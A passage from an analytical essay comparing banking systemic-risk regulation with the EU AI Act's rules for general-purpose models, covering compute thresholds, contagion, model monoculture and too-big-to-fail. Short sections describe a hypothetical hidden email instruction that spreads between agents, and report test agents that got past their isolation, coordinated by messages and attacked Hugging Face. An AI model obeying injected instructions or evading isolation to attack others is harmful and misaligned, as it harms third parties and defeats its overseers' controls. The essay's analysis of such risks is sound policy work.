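Discrimination appears in the recital but is not among the four specified risks. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Code's negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms that vulnerable people might already be suffering. Including such harms would have made providers' costs harder to predict. The Code does direct providers to consider other systemic risks within the five broad types, so a provider could still identify discrimination as one. Hacker and colleagues doubted that providers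 would do so reliably, because the Code emphasizes the specified four so heavily. Their concern is reasonable, especially because providers could use the moderate reading of "specific" as a legal argument for leaving discrimination out.

The academic literature covers many more risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks found in 86 documents, selected from 1,781, into 13 categories. Five of these overlap with the Code's specified risks: control, security, warfare, democracy and information. The other eight are discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance failures, harms to non-humans, irreversible social change and concentration of power. Instability in the financial system, the original meaning of systemic risk, is only one item in the economic category.

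Uuk and colleagues recorded what other researchers had written without judging whether it was plausible, and some of the documents had not been peer reviewed, so the categories are not evidence that all 13 dangers are likely. Their search terms included "societal impact" and "structural harm" as well as "systemic risk", so they were bound to find a wide range. They noted that they use the term differently from people in finance. The researchers they reviewed seem to use "systemic" to mean roughly "large enough to affect a whole society".

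### How supervisors score a bank

Lawmakers and supervisors also need a way to decide who bears the extra duties. For the world's largest banks, they use the Basel Committee's score, which gives equal weight to five categories: size, cross-border activity, connections with other financial institutions, complexity, and how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services. Supervisors calculate the bank's share of the total in each category for a worldwide sample of large banks. Most categories combine several measurements.

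Suppose a bank's shares in the five categories are 3, 2, 4, 1 and 2 percent. Its score is the average, 2.4 percent, or 240 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The capital surcharge rises in steps with the score.

Supervisors can calculate the score from figures that banks report, without imagining a particular disaster. The score is also relative: if a bank stays the same size while the others double in size, its share of the total falls, and so does its score. That makes sense because the bank is now a smaller part of the system, and others could more easily replace it.

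### How the Act classifies a model

For AI models, the main test is the amount of training compute. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. That page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, so the Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold.

A simple formula gives a rough estimate for language models. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each usually a word or part of one. For every token, each parameter accounts for about two operations when the model processes the text and about four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the total compute, then

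C ≈ 6 × N × D.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and the same number of tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. The smaller model would exceed the threshold if its provider trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The formula covers only the main training run. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total also includes fine-tuning, the generation of synthetic training data and other work meant to improve the model before release.

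Only a general-purpose model can belong to the class. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest a lower compute threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models, and require that the model can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

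The Commission makes exceptions for models that do only a narrow range of tasks. A model that transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model even if its training took 10^24 operations, and neither is one that only predicts the weather. The same reasoning could exclude a specialized biology model, however much compute its provider used, even though such a model might greatly concern people worried about biological weapons.

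| | Large banks | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Main measurement | Average share of worldwide totals in five categories | Total operations in training |
| What it estimates | Damage if the bank fails | What the model can do |
| Effect of growth elsewhere | A bank's score falls if other banks grow faster | None, unless the Commission changes the threshold |
| Consequence | A surcharge that rises with the score | The same class, with the same extra duties, for every model above the line |

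Training compute doesn't directly measure the damage a model could do. Two models with identical training could present very different risks if one provider kept tight control over access and the other let anyone download the model and remove its safeguards. The bank score does measure how much a failure would matter, but not how well the bank manages its risks. Unlike a bank, which does its damage by failing, a model could cause a disaster by doing exactly what a user asked.

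Carey objected that the Act divides general-purpose models into only two groups. He thought this abandoned the principle that duties should be proportionate to risk, which the Act follows more closely for particular uses of AI. The stepped surcharge on banks shows that supervisors can make finer distinctions, at least when they trust the measurement. A finer scale for AI based on compute alone might look more precise than it is, because compute is only a rough guide to risk.

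The Commission accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It defends the measure because providers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number. However, the relationship between compute and capability changes as methods improve. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a quarter, a provider could match the 3.6 × 10^25 model with only 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and add other measures, such as benchmarks.

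The number of models in the class can change with each new release. Hacker and colleagues expected the presumption to cover many of the large language models on the market. They also reported that the threshold was already under scrutiny because advances in efficiency and in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, had made compute a less reliable guide.

### What happened to reach

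The Council of the EU's November 2023 draft had a separate test for reach, set at 10,000 business users, which was much closer to how supervisors assess banks. The final Act dropped this test and lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. The number of business users is now one of the Annex XIII criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model by individual decision. The others include the number of end users, the quality or size of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

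The final Act is stricter than the November draft on powerful models with few users and more lenient on popular models with modest abilities. Under the draft, our model with 405 billion parameters would have been below the compute threshold and would have entered the class only if enough businesses used it. Under the final Act, its compute is enough. The model with 70 billion parameters would have entered the class under the draft once it had 10,000 business users. Now it stays out unless its capabilities are high enough on other measures or the Commission designates it.

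The lawmakers don't seem to have updated the whole text after the change. Recital 111 still treats a model's reach as an alternative reason to consider it a systemic risk, as if the November test still applied. Similarly, the article on classification lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in the preceding point, but that point mentions only capabilities. The phrase made sense in the November draft, where it referred to both capabilities and reach.

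If the Commission wanted to designate a widely used but unremarkable model, it could rely on the word "impact" and on the user numbers in Annex XIII. The provider could answer that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. It would have a strong case, since recitals can help interpret a law but cannot override its articles. When the Commission discussed AI agents, it mentioned autonomy and tool use as factors that could be decisive for designation, and both concern a model's capabilities more than the number of people who depend on it.

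### Whether a capable model can escape the class

Hacker and colleagues argued that a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk class only if it also presents systemic risk as Article 3 defines it, although Article 51, read on its own, seems to require only the capabilities. They reasoned that a model might be among the most advanced and still present no systemic risk, for example if its safeguards were nearly perfect.

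The procedure gives them some support. Carey described how a provider whose model meets the threshold can argue that the model's specific characteristics should keep it out of the class. But Recital 111 reads as though high-impact capabilities are sufficient on their own. Either way, the provider has to make the case, so a model above the threshold will normally be in the class unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

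If Hacker and colleagues are right, a provider could keep its model out of the systemic-risk class by using good safeguards. A bank cannot make an equivalent argument, because good management does not lower its Basel score. Exempting a model on this basis would be risky, since users sometimes find ways around safeguards, and the Act's recitals mention that people may remove them. It would also relieve the provider of the extra duties meant to check whether the safeguards work.

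### A theory of risk or a choice of scope

Hacker and colleagues objected most strongly to the Act's focus on the most advanced models. Older and less capable image models can be used for "nudification", the creation of fake sexual pictures of real people, which has already caused serious harm. They also worried that small models built deep into critical infrastructure may matter more than a huge model that few people use. They argued that research on finance and other complex systems looks for systemic risk in how parts interact, whereas the Act looks for it in the properties of a single model.

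They also described a "moving target problem". Each time a better model appears, the previous leaders may stop being among the most advanced and lose their classification, though they are as dangerous as before. The fixed compute threshold reduces this problem, because a model trained with more than 10^25 operations stays above it whatever other companies release. But the problem would return if the Commission raised the threshold to keep up with new models, or if a provider contested its classification by showing that its model was no longer among the most advanced.

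A bank's score also depends on what other banks do, but that relative measure partly reflects the damage the bank's failure would cause. An old AI model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer because a newer one can help more. The old model might matter less if everyone who wanted such help switched to the newer one, but that depends on access and cost, neither of which is part of the definition.

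Defenders of the Act can reply that a threshold is a choice about which companies to regulate and does not have to express a theory of risk, because a law needs a line that companies can easily apply and a regulator with limited staff has to prioritize. Hacker and colleagues largely agreed. They accepted that lawmakers might use compute, benchmarks, release dates or the size of the provider to spare small firms, make the rules clear and concentrate enforcement on the most likely sources of risk. But they wanted the Act to define systemic risk separately from the class of models with extra duties, and to say openly that those models account for only part of that risk.

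Financial regulation already separates the definition of systemic risk from the test for which banks need extra capital. The 2010 Regulation defines the risk without reference to any particular kind of bank, and supervisors use the Basel score to select the banks. They can therefore leave a small bank off the Basel list and still accept that many such banks could cause a crisis together.

The defence works for the compute threshold in Article 51, which is only a presumption and which the Commission can change. It works less well for Article 3, because its definition also determines what a provider has to assess once its model is in the class. A provider could know that its model, though far above the threshold, discriminates against thousands of job applicants, and still argue that this is not a systemic risk because older models do the same. Moving the phrase about high-impact capabilities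 from the definition to the classification rules would remove that argument without adding any models to the class. It would also give providers already in the class more to assess, including some of the harms whose cost was hard to predict when they negotiated the Code.

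## Contagion between banks and between AI systems

The AI Act requires each provider to assess its own model. Crockett warned bank supervisors in 2000 that checking banks one at a time would not keep the whole system safe. The same may be true of AI if many models fail together or if one model's failure causes others to fail.

Banks can get into trouble together through unpaid debts, forced sales, common exposure and runs set off by information. Common exposure has a close counterpart in AI, but the other three have only partial ones.

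### Unpaid debts

The amount a bank can pay depends on what other banks pay it, so the banks' payments have to be calculated together. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) showed how to do this. In its model, a bank pays its debts in full if it can. If it cannot, its creditors share everything it has in proportion to their claims, and its shareholders get nothing.

Let dᵢ be bank i's total debts, and cᵢ the value of its outside assets, such as loans to households. Let aⱼᵢ be the fraction of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. Bank i's payment pᵢ is then

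pᵢ = min(dᵢ, cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢpⱼ).

Eisenberg and Noe proved that some set of payments always satisfies this equation for every bank at once, and that under mild conditions only one set does. One can find it by assuming that every bank pays in full, working out which banks could not, reducing their payments, and repeating until the payments stop changing.

The table shows three banks before and after a loss at bank A.

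| Bank | Outside assets | Claim on another bank | Debts | Capital | Payment after A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | None | 10 to B | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 10 from A | 10 to C | 3 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 10 from B | 13 to depositors | 2 | 12 |

Suppose A's outside assets fall from 11 to 4. A pays all 4 to B. B adds its own 3 and pays 7 to C. C adds its own 5 and pays its depositors 12 of the 13 it owes them. All three banks have defaulted, but the total loss is still the 7 that A lost at the start, with shareholders losing 6 and depositors 1.

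*Rethinking Financial Contagion* (Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico, 2016) explains that in this model generally, the debts pass losses on without adding to them, so the total loss is the same as if all the banks were one big bank. The paper points out that many simulations of bank contagion therefore assume from the start that losses cannot grow. Reassuring results from such simulations are weaker evidence than they seem.

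The answer also depends on what counts as a loss. Glasserman and Young (2015), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, add up the shortfalls in all payments, including those between banks. In this example, A's original loss of 7 plus shortfalls of 6, 3 and 1 makes 17. They argue that loans between banks are valuable because banks use them to manage cash and spread risk. That is a fair reason to care about the shortfalls, but the total of 17 counts some of the same missing money several times.

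Losses do grow when bankruptcy itself costs money. If each failed bank has to spend 1 on legal fees, A can pay only 3, B pays 5 and C pays 9. The depositors now lose 4 instead of 1, and the total loss is 10. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) points out that regulators can do little about the original shock but may be able to prevent this kind of extra damage.

Debts alone are unlikely to cause long chains of defaults. Glasserman and Young consider a mortgage company with capital of 5 that owes money to an investment bank, also with capital of 5. The company has to lose 10 before the bank fails. Under the loss distributions they assume, if the company has a 1 percent chance of losing at least 5, its chance of losing at least 10 is no more than 0.01 percent. They accept that the chance of the first failure can be much higher at times like the run-up to 2008.

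### Why a flawed model is unlike a bad debt

A bank that spreads its borrowing across more lenders does less damage to each if it defaults. If A had owed 1 to each of ten banks with capital of 3 each, it would have paid each of them 0.4, so each would have lost 0.6 and none would have failed. But more links also create more routes for trouble to spread. Glasserman and Young describe simulations by Gai, Haldane and Kapadia in which adding links first raised and then lowered the chance of a funding crisis, while the crises that did happen kept getting worse.

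When several firms use a flawed AI model, each one gets the whole flaw, and each additional firm adds to the total damage without reducing the harm to the others. Capital may help a firm pay for the damage, but it doesn't stop the flaw from spreading. A firm can keep the flaw from reaching its own customers only if someone notices it.

AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, could pass failures to one another in a way more like contagion. For example, an agent might read an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the message to ten other agents. If two of every ten recipients obey, the number of newly affected agents doubles at each step and reaches 1,024 at the tenth. If only one in twenty obeys, the message soon dies out. The instruction spreads more like a disease than a debt, since the sender loses nothing by passing it on.

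The message would spread more easily among similar agents, because an instruction that fools one agent will probably fool others that run on the same model. Common exposure can therefore make contagion worse, and a supervisor would need to know which models the agents run on as well as which agents exchange messages.

### Forced sales

Banks can harm one another without lending to one another. Suppose banks D and E each have assets of 100 and debts of 90, and a rule limits their assets to ten times their capital. D holds 80 in bonds and 20 in loans, while all of E's assets are in the same bonds. D then loses 2 on its loans. Its capital drops to 8, so it may keep only 80 in assets and has to sell 18 of its bonds. If the sale pushes the bond price down by 2 percent, E also loses 2 and has to sell 18 of its bonds, which pushes the price down again.

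Something like this happened among hedge funds in August 2007. According to Glasserman and Young, some funds that traded by algorithm needed cash, perhaps because of losses on mortgage securities, and sold American shares because these were easy to sell. Algorithms at other funds then sold shares too, and losses could spread this way even between funds that owed each other nothing. The turmoil lasted only a few days, but some funds closed.

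Forced sales spread losses between banks by lowering the market prices that all the banks use to value their assets. They have no good counterpart outside finance, because one AI model's failure does not make other models worse. AI trading programs could also spread losses through forced sales, but that would be an ordinary financial crisis involving AI.

The nearest equivalent to bank contagion among AI systems is probably a shortage of computing capacity. Suppose two providers each handle 60 million requests an hour and have room for 80 million. If one breaks down and half its users switch to the other, the second provider faces 90 million requests and may break down too. A cascade like this could interrupt many services, but it would not make either model more likely to help someone build a weapon or to escape human control.

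### Ten firms and one model

The concept of common exposure carries over much more easily from banks to AI systems. Suppose ten firms each rely on an AI model that has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. They could use ten separate models that fail independently, or all use the same one.

| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms that fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
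| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6 percent | 1 percent |
| Chance that all ten fail together | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 percent |

Each firm has the same 1 percent chance of failure whether or not it shares a model with the others, so it has no reason to care what they use. Sharing a model even makes failures less frequent, because the firms fail together. If each firm's failure always does the same harm, sharing doesn't change the total expected harm. But if a failed firm's customers can normally go to one of the other nine, all ten failing at once is much worse than ten failures in different years.

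Ordinary software already creates this problem. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report by the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. The update brought down millions of Windows devices worldwide, and each one had to be fixed by hand.

A shared model can cause harm even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result, a scoring rule that looks best to each decision-maker can leave society worse off than noisier but independent judgements, because everyone who uses the rule makes the same mistakes.

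Suppose loan officers at two banks each wrongly reject 20 percent of sound borrowers, independently, so 4 percent of sound borrowers are rejected by both. Both banks then adopt the same scoring model, which wrongly rejects 10 percent. Each bank now makes better decisions, but the share of sound borrowers who cannot get a loan from either has risen from 4 to 10 percent.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues examined this repeated rejection of the same people, which they called outcome homogenization. They hypothesized that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to reject the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* reports that their work supports this hypothesis. However, Peng and Garg argued in 2024 that monoculture can benefit job applicants on average, although those whom no firm likes do worse. They reasoned that an applicant whom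 one firm likes will probably get several offers and can choose among them.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is not credible, because models from different companies are not really independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how similar models' errors are, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

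Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one leaderboard and 60 percent on another. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced 13 and 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture. If that continues, switching to another leading model will give firms less protection as the models improve.

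Random guessing is a poor baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and a model that gets it wrong picks the most plausible one 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. When two independent models both got the question wrong, they would give the same answer 66 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the 60 percent Kim and colleagues found. Their result about accuracy may have a similar explanation, if the questions that even good models get wrong have especially plausible wrong answers.

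*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this objection more generally, finding that estimates of monoculture can almost disappear depending on how a researcher defines independence and which models and questions the sample includes. Some of the similarity is hard to explain away, though. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and that they chose the same wrong answer in more than 99.8 percent of those cases. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

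The right remedy depends on why the models agree, though the reason may not affect a firm's risk of failing at the same time as its competitors. If the models agree because they share components, buying one built from different components should help. If they agree because every model gets hard questions wrong, firms need another check, such as human review.

A second model may not be a very good check on the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

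The researchers also had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none.

This shows that the models' rankings are correlated, but the rankings could still be correct. Twenty perfect recruiters who each picked a quarter of the applicants for the same kind of job would all reject the same 75 percent. A high exclusion rate is evidence of a shared flaw only if the models reject people who deserved an interview.

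Using many copies of the same model is a more extreme case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents forecast the answers to 50 questions through a prediction market, where forecasters bet on outcomes. The correlation between the errors of two agents running on the same model was about 0.68. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ, a common formula for the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

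N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For ten agents, this gives about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, and a single agent was right 70.2 percent of the time. The margin of error on the market's score was about 5 points, so the market was not clearly worse, but the nine extra agents seem to have added very little. A company that has ten copies of a model check one another's work may be getting much less protection than it thinks.

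### Runs set off by information

After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, people withdrew money from money market funds, which make short-term loans to banks and companies. One fund held Lehman's debt, but the run also hit funds that held none. Borrowers could no longer easily get short-term loans, and the US Treasury guaranteed the funds. Glasserman and Young consider this kind of loss of confidence one of the most important ways financial networks amplify risk.

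Doubts about whether a borrower will repay can cause losses even if nobody defaults, because its lenders may have to record a lower value for what it owes them. Visentin and colleagues cite a Basel Committee estimate that such revaluations caused two-thirds of credit losses of this kind in the crisis, and defaults the rest. The British regulator put the share from revaluations at four-fifths. Visentin and colleagues conclude that authorities could reduce these losses by collecting better data about who owes what to whom, because lenders would then be less uncertain.

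An AI scandal could also frighten people away from similar products. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose trust in it faster than they would in a person. But unlike a sound bank, which can fail because its depositors leave, a sound model works just as well after its users have gone. If the model is dangerous, people ought to stop using it. Stopping suddenly does the most harm when firms no longer know how to do the work themselves.

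Information could spread danger more directly by reaching attackers. If someone publishes a way around one model's safeguards, others will try it on similar models. As in a bank run, the spread of news causes some of the harm, but only if the models share the weakness, so this harm also depends on common exposure.

### Four places where AI risk can arise

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh sort systemic AI risks by where they arise. The first level is a single model that many firms use. If a leading language model is biased, the same bias can affect hiring, lending and content moderation. At the second level, several models fail in similar or connected ways, perhaps because they learned from similar data. The third level covers models built into large platforms, such as the chatbot Grok, which people used to produce nonconsensual sexual images on the social network X. The fourth covers models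 built into institutions, such as a system that uses biased records to decide where to send police.

The first level is common exposure. In the second, Hacker and colleagues include both models that fail alike and agents that affect one another. Separating these two dangers would be useful because their remedies differ. Cutting the connections between agents stops failures from spreading between them but leaves any shared flaw in place. Using more varied models helps with shared flaws but may not stop a message that every model follows.

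The platform level resembles what Danielsson and Shin called endogenous risk, because a recommendation system and its users react to each other. It is harder to find a parallel in finance for the institutional level. A biased policing system could seriously harm one city without any other system failing, so it would not meet Kaufman and Scott's definition. Hacker and colleagues can reasonably call the harm systemic if they mean that it is built into an institution, but it does not involve contagion.

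### Two tests from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced models, investigated and published its findings in August. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them joined the attack.

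Some of this looks like contagion. Young and Glasserman, in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, say that contagion happens when a shock to one firm makes others default through the debts between them. For AI agents, which are linked by messages rather than debts, the equivalent question is whether some joined in because of what others told them.

The agents might have attacked even without the message board. They were working on similar tasks, so they may have had the same reasons to look for a way in, which would make common exposure the cause. The messages alone can't settle this, since people also talk about things they were already planning to do. A better test would be to run the same agents again in a safe copy of the environment, with and without the message board. If far fewer attacked without it, contagion was a large part of the cause.

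Hugging Face was attacked, unlike a bank that fails because another bank hasn't paid it. One company's agents did the damage, and the incident does not show that failures spread among AI providers. It is more useful as a warning about what can happen inside one very large group of agents.

Meta and Google both had incidents in tests that involved the same outside evaluator, Irregular. Contagion is an unlikely explanation, because the incidents did not require any contact between the companies' models. If a mistake in Irregular's set-up contributed to both incidents, this was common exposure through a shared supplier of tests rather than a shared model. If each model did something its own developer had failed to prevent, the shared evaluator may be little more than a coincidence.

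Someone who studies each model separately could easily miss this connection. Meta could examine its own incident carefully and find nothing about Google's, so someone has to see both reports and notice that the same company appears in them.

### AI inside the financial system

Cecchetti and colleagues kept the financial meaning of systemic risk and asked how banks' and investors' use of AI could contribute to a crisis. They listed five sources of systemic risk: assets that banks cannot sell as fast as depositors can withdraw, common exposure, connections between institutions, services with few alternative suppliers, and heavy borrowing.

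Cecchetti and colleagues compared five sources of risk with 11 existing features of AI. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems could add to all five, while the small number of providers and the similarity of models could each add to four. The comparison is useful for identifying possible problems, but it doesn't show which is most serious. They acknowledge that a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four.

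Finance can greatly increase the losses from a shared AI flaw. Suppose banks D and E both use a model that overvalues their bonds. When someone discovers the mistake, both banks record losses on the same day and have to sell, and the falling price causes more losses. The model creates the common exposure, but the banks' debts and the limit on their assets turn it into a crisis. A hospital using a faulty diagnostic model would have no such limit, so the error would not force it to sell anything.

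Cecchetti and colleagues think existing tools can probably keep the financial system resilient if authorities adjust them. Banks might need more capital, for example, and exchanges might need to halt trading more often when prices move sharply. But they also say the concentration of AI providers and the similarity of models may require fundamental changes to the rules. These conclusions are hard to reconcile fully. Capital can absorb losses from almost any cause, including a bad model, but it does not reduce the chance that every bank will suffer them at once.

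Stress tests often use a table of what each bank owes every other bank, and Eisenberg and Noe's calculation needs the same information. If two banks rely on the same AI model but never lend to each other, their entry in the table would be zero, and the table would not show that they share a dependency.

### What data the AI Act collects

EU financial authorities cannot fill that gap by regulating AI providers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. Cecchetti and colleagues also argue that the AI Act is insufficient because it focuses on protecting individuals. That criticism fits the Act's rules on particular uses of AI better than it fits the duties for the most advanced models. Those duties cover harm to society as a whole, but they apply to one model at a time.

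The Act produces some information about links between a model and the firms that use it, because the number of business users is one of the criteria for designating a model. But this count does not distinguish hospitals from games companies, or users that could carry on without the model from those that could not. Ten banks that depended on the model for the same critical task would count the same as any other ten business users.

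There is less information about links between models. Providers must document how they trained their models and what kinds of data they used, and the AI Office can ask to see this documentation. It might find common data sources by comparing documents from several providers. Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents. The AI Office could use those reports to spot a shared evaluator or a trick that worked on several models, if the reports included such details and somebody compared them.

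None of this provides regular data on how models depend on one another or how often they fail together. A provider can consider such risks in its assessment, but it normally cannot see its competitors' internal tests or customer lists. The gap is even bigger for models outside the systemic-risk class, because their providers have no duty to assess systemic risk, however many firms depend on those models.

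Some of the missing data would be fairly easy to collect. Kim and colleagues compared errors on the leaderboards using each model's answer to each question, without needing to see inside any model. An overall score doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistakes as others, so the AI Office could ask providers to run the same tests and submit the individual answers. It would still have to choose a sensible baseline, and answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of how agents behave when they can send one another messages.

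Finding out which firms depend on which models would take more work, because a provider may not know what its customers' customers are doing. Bank supervisors had a similar problem in 2008. When the insurer AIG was about to fail, the US authorities had to decide whether to rescue it even though, according to Glasserman and Young, they did not fully know whom it owed money to.

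## Too big to fail: banks, AI companies and models

The US authorities rescued AIG one day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt without a rescue. A firm is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to prevent it. That expectation can be harmful because lenders who count on a rescue stop worrying about the firm's risks.

The phrase "too big to fail" came up in AI in late 2025, when politicians and investors argued about whether the US government would ever have to rescue OpenAI. But an AI company's bankruptcy and serious harm from its models can each happen without the other, so methods that work on one problem may do nothing about the other.

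### How an expected rescue makes a bank riskier

Suppose a large bank has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. The lenders need about 1 percent a year in extra interest to cover the expected loss. If they believe the government would repay them in four cases out of five, they need only 0.2 percent. If the bank owes 500 billion, it then saves 4 billion a year in interest.

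The expected rescue also removes a check on the bank's risk-taking. A bank with assets of 100, debts of 92 and capital of 8 might consider a bet with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 20. On average the bet loses 5. The shareholders gain 10 if it succeeds but can lose only their 8 if it fails, so they gain 1 on average. The lenders bear the other 12 of the loss, and would normally charge more or refuse to lend to a bank that made such bets. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to do either. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss.

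American creditors had good reason to expect rescues after 1984, when the federal deposit insurer protected every creditor of Continental Illinois, including depositors with far more than the insured limit. Congressman Stewart McKinney popularized the phrase "too big to fail" at a hearing on the case. Lehman's bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 seemed to contradict this expectation, but the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities, so its failure would have passed those losses back to them. After the panic that followed Lehman's collapse, creditors could reasonably conclude that governments would not let a similar firm fail again.

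Borrowing costs fit this account. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton estimated in 2013 that expected government support had made borrowing cheaper for large financial institutions by 0.28 percentage points on average between 1990 and 2010, and by more than 1.2 points in 2009. Nobody can observe what these institutions would have paid if investors had expected no rescue, so any such estimate depends on how well researchers account for other differences between large and small firms.

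### Making banks safe to fail

After 2008 the G20 countries agreed on Financial Stability Board reforms that combined more loss-absorbing funds, closer supervision and better arrangements for resolution (the orderly winding-up or restructuring of a failing bank). Extra capital works partly by making shareholders less willing to take risks. If the bank in the example had capital of 20, its shareholders would bear the whole loss if the bet failed, so they would turn it down.

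Debt that converts into shares gives a bank a second layer of protection. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 has 72 in deposits, 20 in convertible bonds and 8 in capital, and then loses 15. The loss wipes out the shareholders' 8 and 7 of the bondholders' money. The authorities turn the remaining 13 of bonds into shares, so the bondholders own a bank with assets of 85, deposits of 72 and capital of 13. Depositors and taxpayers lose nothing. A resolution plan sets out how to do this, usually over a weekend, while payments and other essential services continue.

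The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, with net benefits for society. It acknowledged in the full evaluation that gaps remained. It also had to rely on indirect evidence, such as investors' apparent expectations, because few banks had gone through resolution in the previous decade. According to Finadium, a financial research firm, the 2020 draft found that the funding advantage of systemically important banks had declined since 2012 but was still larger than before the crisis.

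The economist Martin Hellwig objected in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* that the evaluation treated capital too narrowly, as a way to avoid bankruptcy and discourage risk-taking. A bank with ample capital also has less need to sell assets after a loss, and such forced sales spread trouble to other banks in a crisis.

The best test so far came in March 2023, when depositors fled Credit Suisse, one of the world's systemically important banks, although it still met its capital requirements. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan but instead arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs, with emergency loans from the central bank and a government guarantee of up to 9 billion francs against losses. They also wrote off about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses, but left the bank's other bail-in bonds untouched.

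The reforms did more to reduce the cost of a rescue than to end the expectation that banks would be rescued. UBS gave up the guarantee that August without having drawn on it, so the rescue cost the public much less than it might have, and some investors lost their money. But when a global bank was failing, the authorities chose a state-supported merger over the procedure they had spent a decade preparing, and the merger left Switzerland with an even bigger bank.

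### When an AI company runs out of money

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to reach annualized revenue of over $20 billion that year. The company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years for computing infrastructure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. Spread evenly, that is $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the expected revenue. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the company, put its losses in the first half of 2025 at $13.5 billion in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

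On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, supported a government guarantee for this kind of spending. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quoted her as saying that a backstop "can really drop the cost of the financing". Large banks enjoy the same funding advantage from an implicit guarantee, whereas she was proposing an explicit one. She withdrew the remark that evening. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models and that others would replace any that failed (Dataconomy, 2025). Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that it should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix.

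OpenAI had nevertheless sought other help, urging the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI servers and data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025). Warren suspected that the company was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy until a rescue became unavoidable. But a tax credit open to a whole industry differs from a promise to repay one company's lenders, because it doesn't depend on the company being in trouble.

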